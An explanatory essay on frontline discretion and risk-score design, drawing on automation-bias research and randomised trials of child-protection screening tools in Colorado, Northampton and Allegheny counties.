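# How the design of risk scores supports or displaces the judgement of frontline officers

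## Frontline discretion, risk scores and the ways judgement is displaced

A risk score is a number or level that a statistical model gives a case to express how likely a defined future event is, such as a violent partner attacking again, a child entering foster care or a jobseeker still being out of work in a year. Public agencies in many countries now show such scores to their officers, a term used here for all frontline staff who make decisions about individual cases, including police officers, caseworkers, employment advisers and the call screeners who answer child-abuse hotlines. The law usually leaves the decision to the officer rather than the model, and gives the officer discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes in light of the individual case. Agencies hope that scores will make those choices more accurate and more consistent. But depending partly on how the score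 is designed, officers may simply confirm it, or may distrust it and ignore it even when it is right.

### Why officers have discretion, and who can take it over

The standard account of frontline discretion is American and predates risk scores of this kind. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because their individual decisions add up to what citizens get from government. Detailed rules do not remove this power. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively, and no police officer could arrest everyone he saw break the law in a working day.

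Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion persists. First, some situations are too complicated for a programmed format; nobody can write instructions for stepping into a hostile confrontation. Second, some situations call for a response to the person, since the public wants agencies to be impartial but also compassionate in special circumstances. Third, discretion sustains the standing of the work, because officers think better of a job in which they exercise judgement and clients believe that their well-being depends on the officer. This third reason explains why discretion survives more than it justifies it. Lipsky did not admire the results. Officers with too many cases and too little time process people in batches, and at worst they fall back on favouritism, stereotypes and routine.

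How much discretion a statute leaves officials depends on its form. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) distinguishes laws with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into a decision tree, from laws that only list the interests an official has to weigh. An example of the first kind is a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, and an example of the second is a duty to step in where a child needs protection.

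Their history of Dutch student grants shows how software can remove an official's discretion in practice while leaving it formally in place. Grant officials once knew their students, telephoned to ask how they were doing and judged need case by case. They also gave girls less money on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced staff to standardise the step before it, because a template letter needs fixed categories of decision, and those categories need fixed facts. By the early 1980s officials were still responsible for every application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. An act of 1986 then set out the whole assessment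 in detail, and after that a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

Discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who now chose the definitions and decided what vague terms meant. They could also get the law wrong. A Dutch administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules that designers had built into the student-finance algorithm.

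This argument does not fully apply to risk scores. Bovens and Zouridis confined it to agencies that process thousands of routine cases, and left open whether it would hold for policing or teaching. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) kept that limit for police and social work, but observed that algorithms already influence where police forces send their officers. It also granted that officials in complex areas of law keep some control through the information they enter, and reported other researchers' view that software hides frontline discretion without shifting it. A risk score provides a forecast, and the officer is supposed to decide what to do with it, but the score's designers choose the event, the data and the line between "medium" and "high". Dividing the work this way carries its own risks. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems in which most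 errors arose where the system gave officials incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. They suggested that a person using a half-capable computer might be the third-best arrangement, behind both the old officials and full automation.

### When an officer may depart from a score

Officers use discretion legitimately when they act within their legal power, consider the individual case, rely on relevant reasons and can account for the decision to someone able to review it. The Continental administrative law that Bovens and Zouridis describe includes all of these conditions. Officials need a statutory basis to act, must prepare decisions carefully and may not use a power for a purpose other than its own. They must also give reasons, and citizens can go to court. Common-law courts protect the duty to consider the individual case through a rule against fettering discretion.

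Suppose a family's high risk score is largely due to the father's criminal record, but the caller has just told the hotline screener that he emigrated last year. The screener knows a fact that the model lacked, which is the clearest good reason to depart from a score. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, explain why such situations will keep arising however good the data become. An official who meets a novel case can rethink what the rule is for before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned from earlier cases and can be corrected only after the decision, if feedback arrives at all.

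Now suppose a second screener closes the same report because neighbours are always complaining about "families like that", or because she has closed every report from that street for years. Prejudice and habit are not relevant reasons, but the record of her decision would show the same high score and closed report as her colleague's.

Two of Lipsky's cases illustrate the difficulty. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants stretched the provisions for exceptions, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and processed their files while other applicants' files remained lost. Doctors in Veterans Administration hospitals, whom the rules barred from treating outpatients,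 apparently put patients on a list for pre-admission tests so they could treat them anyway. After the administration allowed outpatient care, the list in one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 people moved directly to the new programme. Both groups hid their reasons, which were medical for the doctors and discriminatory for the housing staff, by using a category meant for something else. An override, which is an officer's recorded departure from a tool's output, helps distinguish such cases only if officers write down their real reasons and somebody reads them.

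An officer can also be right to depart from an accurate score. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) points out that the standing rule in homelessness services often gives a scarce place to the most vulnerable household, although another household might gain more. A correct forecast of harm does not show whether a given measure would prevent that harm or be proportionate.

### The parts of a decision aid

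What officers call "the score" is usually a bundle of parts, which designers can alter one at a time.

| Part | What designers settle | What it may do to the officer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Event predicted | Which event the number refers to, and over what period | A named event can be weighed against other facts; a bare "risk" leaves officers to read their own fears into it |
| Inputs | Which records the model uses | Officers who know the inputs can recognise a fact outside the model; others may count the same fact twice |
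| Scale | A probability, a rank or a few levels | A few levels are quick to read but hide how close a case lies to the line |
| Recommendation or threshold | Whether a score leads to advice or to a default action | The burden of giving reasons can fall on the officer who wants something else |
| Explanation | Which factors the officer sees behind the score | It can help the officer to check the score, or only reassure |
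| Screen | When and how the output appears | A score that comes before the case file can colour the reading of the file |
| Override procedure | What a departure costs, and who must approve it | Every extra form or signature makes agreement the easier course |

A screener can combine an estimate such as "a 30 per cent chance of removal from the home within two years" with what the caller said. A designer who turns that estimate into the recommendation "investigate" has already weighed the harm of a needless investigation against the harm of a missed case. An agency that sets a presumptive threshold goes further, making the action the default above a certain score unless someone with authority overrides it.

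Tools used in the same line of work can differ in almost every respect. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow studied three tools from British and American children's services. A British dashboard flagged children who met preset criteria, using data such as school attendance and free school meals. In an American county, a machine-learning model gave intake teams a risk score. A second British tool, also built on machine learning, produced a two-page brief with a risk summary, a chronology and guidance on suitable interventions.

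### Following too much and checking too little

The best-known evidence on deference to computer advice comes from aviation research. In automation bias, a tool's output replaces a person's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two errors of this kind. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem the aid failed to flag, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

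In the first of the five studies, 80 students did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported waypoints. They had 100 events to respond to over eight trials. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Even so, on average they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 in the group without a monitor, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student with the monitor followed none of the wrong instructions.

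The students underestimated the machine's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent, but they still deferred to it. This is a concern for any agency whose main safeguard is a reminder that the score may be wrong.

Automation bias can coexist with a net benefit. In the NASA report, students with the monitor gave more correct responses over all 100 events than those without it, 88.67 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. These totals complicate the summary of an experiment of the same design in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which said that people without the aid outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated that gap as an alarm about cockpit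 design. Whether a tool brings a net benefit depends on how often it errs and how much harm its errors do. The results should be applied to officers with caution, because the students could check the monitor against a perfect gauge within seconds, and a caseworker has no equivalent.

Some obvious remedies for automation bias had limited effect. In an experiment with two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs made errors of commission and omission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an instruction than to notice a problem the system has not flagged. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and varied how accountable they were held for their performance. The imposed accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable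 double-checked more and erred less. That second result is a correlation, and careful pilots may feel more accountable.

Workload is part of the explanation. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) tied complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, to situations where other tasks compete for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Lipsky's officers, with their large caseloads, work in much the same conditions. If they have too little attention to spare, telling them to "use professional judgement" does not give them more. Alberdi (2009) similarly warns that the term "over-reliance" can misstate the causes, and that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, address only some of them.

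The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a person disregards advice that would have led to a better decision. Snow cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people gave up on an algorithm more readily than on a human judge who had made the same mistake. One of Snow's interviewees stopped using the dashboard after she went to a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high risk and learned there that the child had died. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

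### Ignoring, deferring and combining

Laboratory studies seldom show what officers do with a score in their daily work. Snow's small 2021 study examined this directly. She interviewed 13 practitioners at four sites and gave each three realistic cases to talk through. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, meaning they were willing to reconsider a decision because of it. Five ignored it and one deferred to it. The figures add up to more than 13 because two people showed more than one pattern. Five of the 13 were not actively using their tool at the time, so their answers were hypothetical.

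The single case of deference came from a practitioner who had said that flags would not guide her decisions. In a scenario where the dashboard showed five flags for a child she knew and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects this was caution more than deference, since people in child protection fear missing a case above all. Nobody in the sample said they would drop a case against their own judgement because the score was low.

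Snow found five conditions among the practitioners who combined:

- They understood the tool, including its data and its limits.
- They admitted that human judgement has limits and biases too.
- They saw some value in it for their own work.
- They had a chance to give feedback or to change something about it.
- Its output largely matched what they already expected.

Practitioners who ignored the tool tended to show the reverse. Some rejected their tool because they thought it could not consider what a social worker sees on a home visit, but both machine-learning tools drew on case notes. An officer with that misconception cannot tell which facts the model leaves out. People with the same tool and the same training understood it very differently, so neither the training nor the interface seems to explain the difference.

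Snow does not treat the last condition on the list, trusting a tool because it agrees with you, as a merit. It is confirmation bias, and it borders on selective adherence, the habit of following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype or an existing view. Combining does not guarantee good judgement either, since seven of the nine who combined also showed signs of bias. In one test case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, and practitioners heard that a nearly identical case had been wrongly closed the week before. Several said they would now be more careful with this boy, partly out of worry. Others gave extra weight to his attendance because of their own specialism, although the tool had already taken attendance into account.

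The study drew on 13 interviews and had no data on outcomes, so it cannot establish that any of the conditions causes good use, or that combining the score with judgement leads to better decisions for children. Snow acknowledges that the people who design such tools were still assuming that combining the two is superior.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

Agencies that want to know whether officers still decide often look at the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches what the tool indicated. This rate reveals little. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and officers override it in 50. The agreement rate is 95 per cent whether those overrides correct the tool's errors or introduce new ones.

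If the overrides fall at random, 45 of them replace a right decision with a wrong one and five correct an error. That leaves 900 − 45 + 5 = 860 right decisions, fewer than the 900 that officers would have reached by never overriding the tool. If all 50 overrides correct the tool's errors, 950 decisions are right, although officers still follow the tool in the same 95 per cent of cases.

More generally, let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *r* the share that officers override, and *h* the share of overrides that hit an error. The share of right decisions is then *a* + *r*(2*h* − 1), so overrides help only when *h* is above one half. If officers chose cases to override at random, *h* would be 0.1 in this example, so their overrides must hit errors more than five times as often as random ones would. How often officers override the tool therefore does not show how good their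 judgement is. Nor does frequent agreement show that they defer to the tool, since an officer may have read the file first and reached the same view independently.

Evaluators therefore need to know *h*, which is hard to measure because when a screener closes a report, nobody may ever learn what an investigation would have found. "Right" also has to mean the right decision, which is not always the same as a correct forecast.

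Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to a tool's accuracy. Pokharel and colleagues treat overrides as a limited supply, because free places, supervisors' patience and staff time all run out. In their model, a caseworker overrides only when the gain in the present case exceeds the value of saving the override for a later one. With two decisions left and one override, that value is the expected gain from the second decision. The best policy is to wait for a rare case when most gains are modest but a few are very large, and to use the override early when gains are fairly uniform.

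Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The "default" in those data was a rule they reconstructed from past assignments, not advice shown to caseworkers. Departures from the rule shifted towards a type of housing when recent exits had freed places there, and were most frequent on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. They caution that staffing and intake schedules could also produce the calendar pattern. Either way, an agency's agreement rate could rise because the shelters were full.

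## Child-protection trials in Colorado and Northampton County: a score that staff are free to ignore

A randomised trial can show whether a score helps officers decide well, which an agreement rate cannot. In such a trial, an agency shows the score for some families and withholds it for others, and researchers then follow the children in both groups. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of this kind from one of the largest counties in Colorado, where child-protection staff could consult a score but did not have to follow it. Studies of risk scores in three other American counties make the evidence more mixed.

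### How the score reaches the team

Most reports to the Colorado county's child-abuse hotline go to a team meeting on the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, each with about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. A team either screens a report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out, and then the family often never learns of the report. Teams screen in about 30 per cent of reports.

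Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built the tool. It estimates how likely the agency is to remove a child to foster care within two years of the report. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files, although it too depends partly on officials' discretion. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty that discards weak predictors, trained on about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. It can use several hundred variables, but not race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. When it compares a child whom the agency later removed with one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher risk about three times in four.

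The model does not take into account the current allegation, such as a caller's description of a burn or a drunken parent, because the county does not upload the text of new reports to the state servers that compute the score. Staff could look up nearly all the information the model does use.

In the meeting, someone first read the caller's account aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool and read out a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the report. The screen displayed the highest score in the household most prominently. A chart showed the chance of removal at each score: less than 0.5 per cent at 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. Workers knew what the model predicted and what kind of data it used, but the screen did not show why a particular score was high or low, and it made no recommendation. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.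 Managers encouraged staff to consult the score, but staff faced no penalty for leaving the tool unopened. Investigators who later visited the family did not receive the score.

Training before the trial used two examples to show why the score could not settle a case. A child with no history would get a low score, but if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, state law required an investigation. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The law, rather than the tool, therefore limited the teams' freedom both to open an investigation and to decline one.

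### What happened to the children

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to the score group or the control group, and a child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again. For control families, the team opened the same screen but saw no score. Where a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of cases.

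Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which have the advantage of coming from outside the agency. They counted six kinds of visit starting 30 days after the report, put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index.

| Outcome | Change with the score | p-value | Registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 | Its parts, but not the index |
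| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 | Yes |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 | Yes |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 | Yes |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 | Yes |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | −16% | 0.585 | Yes |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 | Yes |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 | No |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the six changes has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the index that combines them is just below 0.05, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that way of combining the visits in advance. Most of the alternative indices they tried gave similar results, while a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100).

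The effect is modest but not trivial. Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the harm index than other children, and access to the score lowered the index by about a ninth of that gap. The result is supported by the 11 per cent of children in the group with access for whom staff tried to open the score but the system failed to show it. These children fared about the same as the control group. The size of the effect remains uncertain, however. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) had put the fall in injuries at 29 per cent.

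The findings on inequality are much less secure. In the control group, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and when the score was available the two rates were close. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and the result depends on splitting scores at the median. The test that Grimon and Mills had registered, which uses the full 1-to-20 scale, shows no significant effect. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in their use of a statistical command.

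### Better choices without following the score

When the teams saw the score, they investigated no more families overall than when they did not, and no more of the high-scoring children. Whether or not they saw it, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a much lower score. Anyone judging the tool by how often the teams' decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that it had no effect.

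If harm still fell, teams must have chosen different children at similar levels of risk. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children teams screened out. Since no investigator visited these children, their later hospital visits indicate how well the team had judged the danger. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among the children teams sent for investigation, investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

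Another visit may add little for some high-scoring children, since three in ten of those with the highest score had an investigation in the previous year. Suppose two families each score 18 because of long histories. In one, a neighbour repeats a complaint that an investigator has already examined, and in the other, a new partner has just moved in. A team that wants to prevent harm has more reason to visit the second family, but the score won't reflect this if the records contain nothing about the new partner.

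The meeting notes are consistent with this account. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's past and left them free to ask what had changed. They chose the word lists themselves, so the notes make this explanation plausible but do not really test it.

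Almost all of the benefit went to children in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills defined these in three ways: the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital for a reason that might point to maltreatment. Under each definition, they found almost no effect in simpler cases. This is consistent with the tool easing a mental burden, but it does not establish that the score itself mattered. Grimon and Mills accept that any prompt for the team to think about the family's history might have produced the benefit.

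In an earlier draft, teams with the score seemed slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it (p = 0.098). Grimon and Mills now attribute this to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, where the notes confirm that staff did not use the tool. The score cannot have changed those decisions, so there is a good reason to exclude the children. But Grimon and Mills excluded them after the odd result had appeared, which is another reason to want a second trial of the same design.

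### Would the score have done better alone?

If the score predicts harm and teams do not follow it, perhaps they should. The county could not test this directly, because the law compels some investigations and rules out others. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened to the control group if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, which keeps the number of investigations the same. They handled the children in three ways:

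- Where the team's actual decision matched the rule, they used the child's actual hospital record.
- Where the team had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This assumption favours the rule.
- Where the rule would have investigated and the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit. A child with recorded harm *y* gets the value max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *R* is the benefit of an investigation and *H* is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

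Nobody knows *R*, the amount by which an investigation lowers harm, so the researchers tried a range of values. For values below one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between children in foster care and the rest, teams with the score did better on average than the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because the second assumption favours the rule, even a tie is evidence against it. However, the calculation also assumes that *R* is the same for every child, while the explanation for the teams' success is that some children gain more from a visit than others. The rule would do worse than estimated if high-scoring children gain less than average, and better if they gain more.

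A milder reform would require teams to investigate every child above a certain score. To assess this option, Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out. When teams worked without the tool, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory investigation might have protected some of them. With the tool, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Teams that could see the score seem to have picked out most of the endangered children without being forced to, although this estimate is also imprecise (p = 0.070).

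On its own, the rule would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that this would have made those children safer.

### Leaving some facts to the workers

Grimon and Mills argue that an agency may do better to keep some information out of the model. In their view, people combine their judgement well with a tool's output when they know something relevant that the tool lacks and are aware that they know it. The Colorado workers had the caller's account, which the model did not. According to Grimon and Mills, this also reminded the workers that their own diligence still mattered. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which suggests that people and algorithms together are more likely to outperform either alone when the people are better at the task to begin with.

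Dividing information clearly between the score and the worker also guards against the double counting that Snow saw in her interviews. A Colorado worker cannot count the new allegation twice, because the score does not include it. She can still count the family's history twice if she treats a high score and a long case file as separate warnings.

The trial did not test this argument. No team received a fuller model for comparison, and the model was narrow partly because the text of new reports never reached the servers. Leaving information out also has a drawback, since better prediction could in principle protect more children. Grimon and Mills calculated what would happen if the agency could foresee exactly which children would come to harm and investigated those. With this perfect foresight, the agency would do better than the teams with the score if an investigation lowers harm by more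 than half a standard deviation. No real model comes near that accuracy. Still, an agency that withholds data from its model assumes that workers will use the data better than the model would.

Grimon and Mills also single out the role of the team. State law requires group decisions here, so the trial could not compare groups with individuals. Some of the gaps between groups of children shrank more with larger teams, but the overall fall in harm did not differ detectably with team size, and staff were not randomly assigned to meetings. After watching meetings, Grimon and Mills thought that colleagues kept one another in the habit of using the tool. A group may also protect against deference to the score, since a worker who doubts it has to explain why in front of four others. But the two-person flight crews described earlier did no better than people working alone, so a group may not be a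 reliable safeguard.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, include discussion that staff may leave out of written notes. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, soon after the county introduced a tool from the same New Zealand centre. This tool also gave a score from 1 to 20 for removal within two years, with a chart of probabilities, and did not take the new report into account. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the score.

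Unlike the larger county, Douglas County told its teams to review the family's history, read the report, discuss it and reach an assessment before opening the score. Teams therefore already had a position to defend when they saw the score. If it matched their assessment, they said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. Some teams made a game of guessing the number before they looked.

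Caseworkers did not know how to interpret scores in the middle of the scale. One who saw a 12 said, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." She could have found out from the chart on the same screen, which showed the share of children with such scores whom agencies had later removed, but caseworkers discussed only the score. Staff in the larger county also seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

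When a team disagreed with a score, caseworkers mostly looked for reasons the score was wrong. They said that it relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular facts such as parental drinking, or missed the context. In one meeting, a team screened out a boy with a score of 19 and a report that suggested neglect, after a member pointed out that he had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. In four cases, teams justified closing a report by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor.

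It is not always clear from the transcripts whether such reasoning is sound or an excuse. The complaint that the score did not take account of the present report was correct, and the county's training had made the same point. Other explanations were mistaken. Caseworkers attributed a low score to a parent's single drink-driving charge, or expected a high one because of a parent's criminal record, although this model contained no data on parents' criminal cases. Some admitted that they had not read the training material, and some did not know which records went into the score. An officer who is wrong about the inputs may think she is correcting a flaw that the model does not have.

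Only two decisions changed after a team saw a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to return to some cuts the team had been unable to explain. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable closing the report, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Both times, staff went back to the facts of the report because of the score, which is how a decision aid should work. Across the 207 reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72).

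They conclude that this habit of discounting scores limits what a tool can achieve, and the trial that produced their recordings gives them some support. Three of them, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, published that trial in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, describing an earlier version, also mention slightly shorter discussions. They add that disruption from the pandemic and the method of randomisation left the trial too weak to detect effects on children. Douglas County had randomised by team and day, so a family reported several times could be in the control group one month and have its score on the screen the next.

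### Mornings, afternoons and colours

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county, in the western United States, which they do not name. The county introduced a score of the same type in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something like an experiment. The data cover about 130,000 records of reported children from 2020 to 2023, though the main regressions use fewer than 7,000.

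Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the low-risk families they did investigate down a less intrusive track. They found no general change in how teams handled high-risk reports. They describe the effects as small and say that these faded over time, even though supervisors seem to have consulted the tool increasingly often. They suggest that staff may have learned from the score and no longer needed it, or may have kept opening it but paid it less attention.

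The evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. Before the tool arrived, the county had no reliable record of which meetings took place in the morning, so nobody can check whether morning and afternoon teams already made different decisions. After it arrived, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent. That gap is about as large as the reductions for low-risk reports that the study attributes to the score, but in the opposite direction. With the full set of statistical controls, the reduction for low-risk reports is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

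Besides the number, supervisors saw a category from "very low" to "very high" and a colour from green to red. The agency had deliberately attached no action to any colour. In one part of the study, Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports with nearly the same underlying probability on either side of each boundary. They found no jump in decisions at most boundaries, but teams investigated more often and chose the formal track more often just above the boundary between orange and red. The rate of investigation unexpectedly moved the other way at the lowest boundary, which suggests caution about all of these results. If the effect at the top boundary is real, a colour can act as a recommendation even when the agency didn't intend one.

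### Northampton County: a score for supervisors

Staff in Northampton County responded to the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received the score alongside the standard case records. When supervisors had the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial produced no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

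This looks like the response a designer would hope for, since attention went to the cases with the highest scores. It is harder to say whether the children were better off. Foster placement is a drastic step, and more placements help only if the children needed them. Fewer later reports are encouraging, but a child who has left home is also less likely to be reported for what happens there. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports in Colorado, and they regard such reports as a noisy measure because so much depends on who happens to be watching the family.

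### Why the results differ

The findings from the two Colorado counties differ less than they first appear to. In both, the score had no clear relation to the decision to investigate, and staff readily departed from high scores. Eiermann and colleagues took this as a sign that the tool did little. Grimon and Mills, who had hospital records, saw the same pattern but also found signs that staff made better choices. Transcripts can show that a team changed its decision after seeing a score, but not that a score raised earlier in the conversation led the team to ask a better question. The difference in findings may therefore be due partly to the methods and partly to chance, since the larger trial's main result is close to the limit of statistical significance.

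Of the design features, timing is the most promising explanation. In the larger county, the team heard the score after the caller's account but before its discussion, so the score could still influence what people talked about. In Douglas County, the team heard it after they had made up their minds, when it could do little except confirm their decision or annoy them. Showing the score late protects independent judgement but probably makes the score less useful. The comparison is only suggestive because no one randomised the timing in these counties, but laboratory experiments have varied the order directly.

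Staff's understanding of the tool may also have mattered. Grimon and Mills report that at the end of the trial, supervisors could still correctly say that the tool summarised a family's history and did not measure every future danger. In Douglas County, observers who visited in the early months found that understanding was patchy despite three hours of mandatory training, though it may have improved later. But a tool's effects can also fade over time, as they did in the western county. In the larger Colorado trial, the last quarter of the children showed no benefit either, though Grimon and Mills think this is because the follow-up for those children was short.

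In Northampton, the score informs a supervisor's decision about which cases deserve closer scrutiny. A ranking by risk is close to what she needs for this, and her options go beyond yes or no because she can add services for a family. A hotline team, by contrast, has to judge whether a particular allegation meets a legal test, and a score that does not take the allegation into account can provide only background. These differences may explain why high scores had more effect in Northampton, but the counties differ in many other ways.

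The researchers' ties to the developers also vary. Vaithianathan, who leads the tool's development, co-wrote the morning and afternoon study. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, but their trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the centre that built the tool supplied the scores and the random assignments. None of Eiermann's team helped develop the Douglas County tool. The study Vaithianathan co-wrote reports small and fading effects, so closer ties to the developers did not always go with more favourable findings.

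Haim and Vaithianathan's proposals are more favourable to the tool. They suggest that agencies could presume an investigation for every report in the two highest categories unless the team overrides this and gives reasons. They point out that the score predicted removals better than the screeners' decisions did. Grimon and Mills, judging by hospital visits, found that once teams could see the score, requiring them to follow it would add little. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The model was designed to predict removal, which is itself an agency decision, so it can predict removals well without identifying the children whom an investigation would protect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has adopted a presumption of this kind for its highest scores.

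## Allegheny County: a score with a threshold that presumes investigation

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a high enough score makes investigation the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report instead. The county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, built by a team Vaithianathan led, in August 2016. It was the first county to give child-protection staff an automated risk model. Like the Colorado tools, the model gives a score from 1 to 20, but the Colorado agencies did not tie any action to the score.

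### How the score becomes a default

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the state's legal definition of abuse, so screeners have no choice about those reports. The county decides whether to investigate the others, which mostly allege neglect. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied 79,725 of these other reports from 2010 to 2019. Staff screened in 44 per cent of them.

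Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's records in the county's data warehouse, including earlier child-protection cases, arrests and other contact with county services. They had little guidance on how to weigh those records, and managers could not tell whether anyone had read them. The county's human services department reports that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). "Risk" here presumably means the tool's own estimate, so the figures measure how much screeners differed from the tool, not how often they were wrong.

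Today the screener takes down the allegation, checks it with the caller and against official records, and adds any household members not yet listed. After reviewing the allegation and the family's history, she runs the tool. For each child in the home, it estimates how likely a court is to order the child's removal within two years. The screen shows only the highest score. The model does not use race. It uses only information that the screener could find herself, though she may not have time to look, because her office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. After seeing the score, she makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

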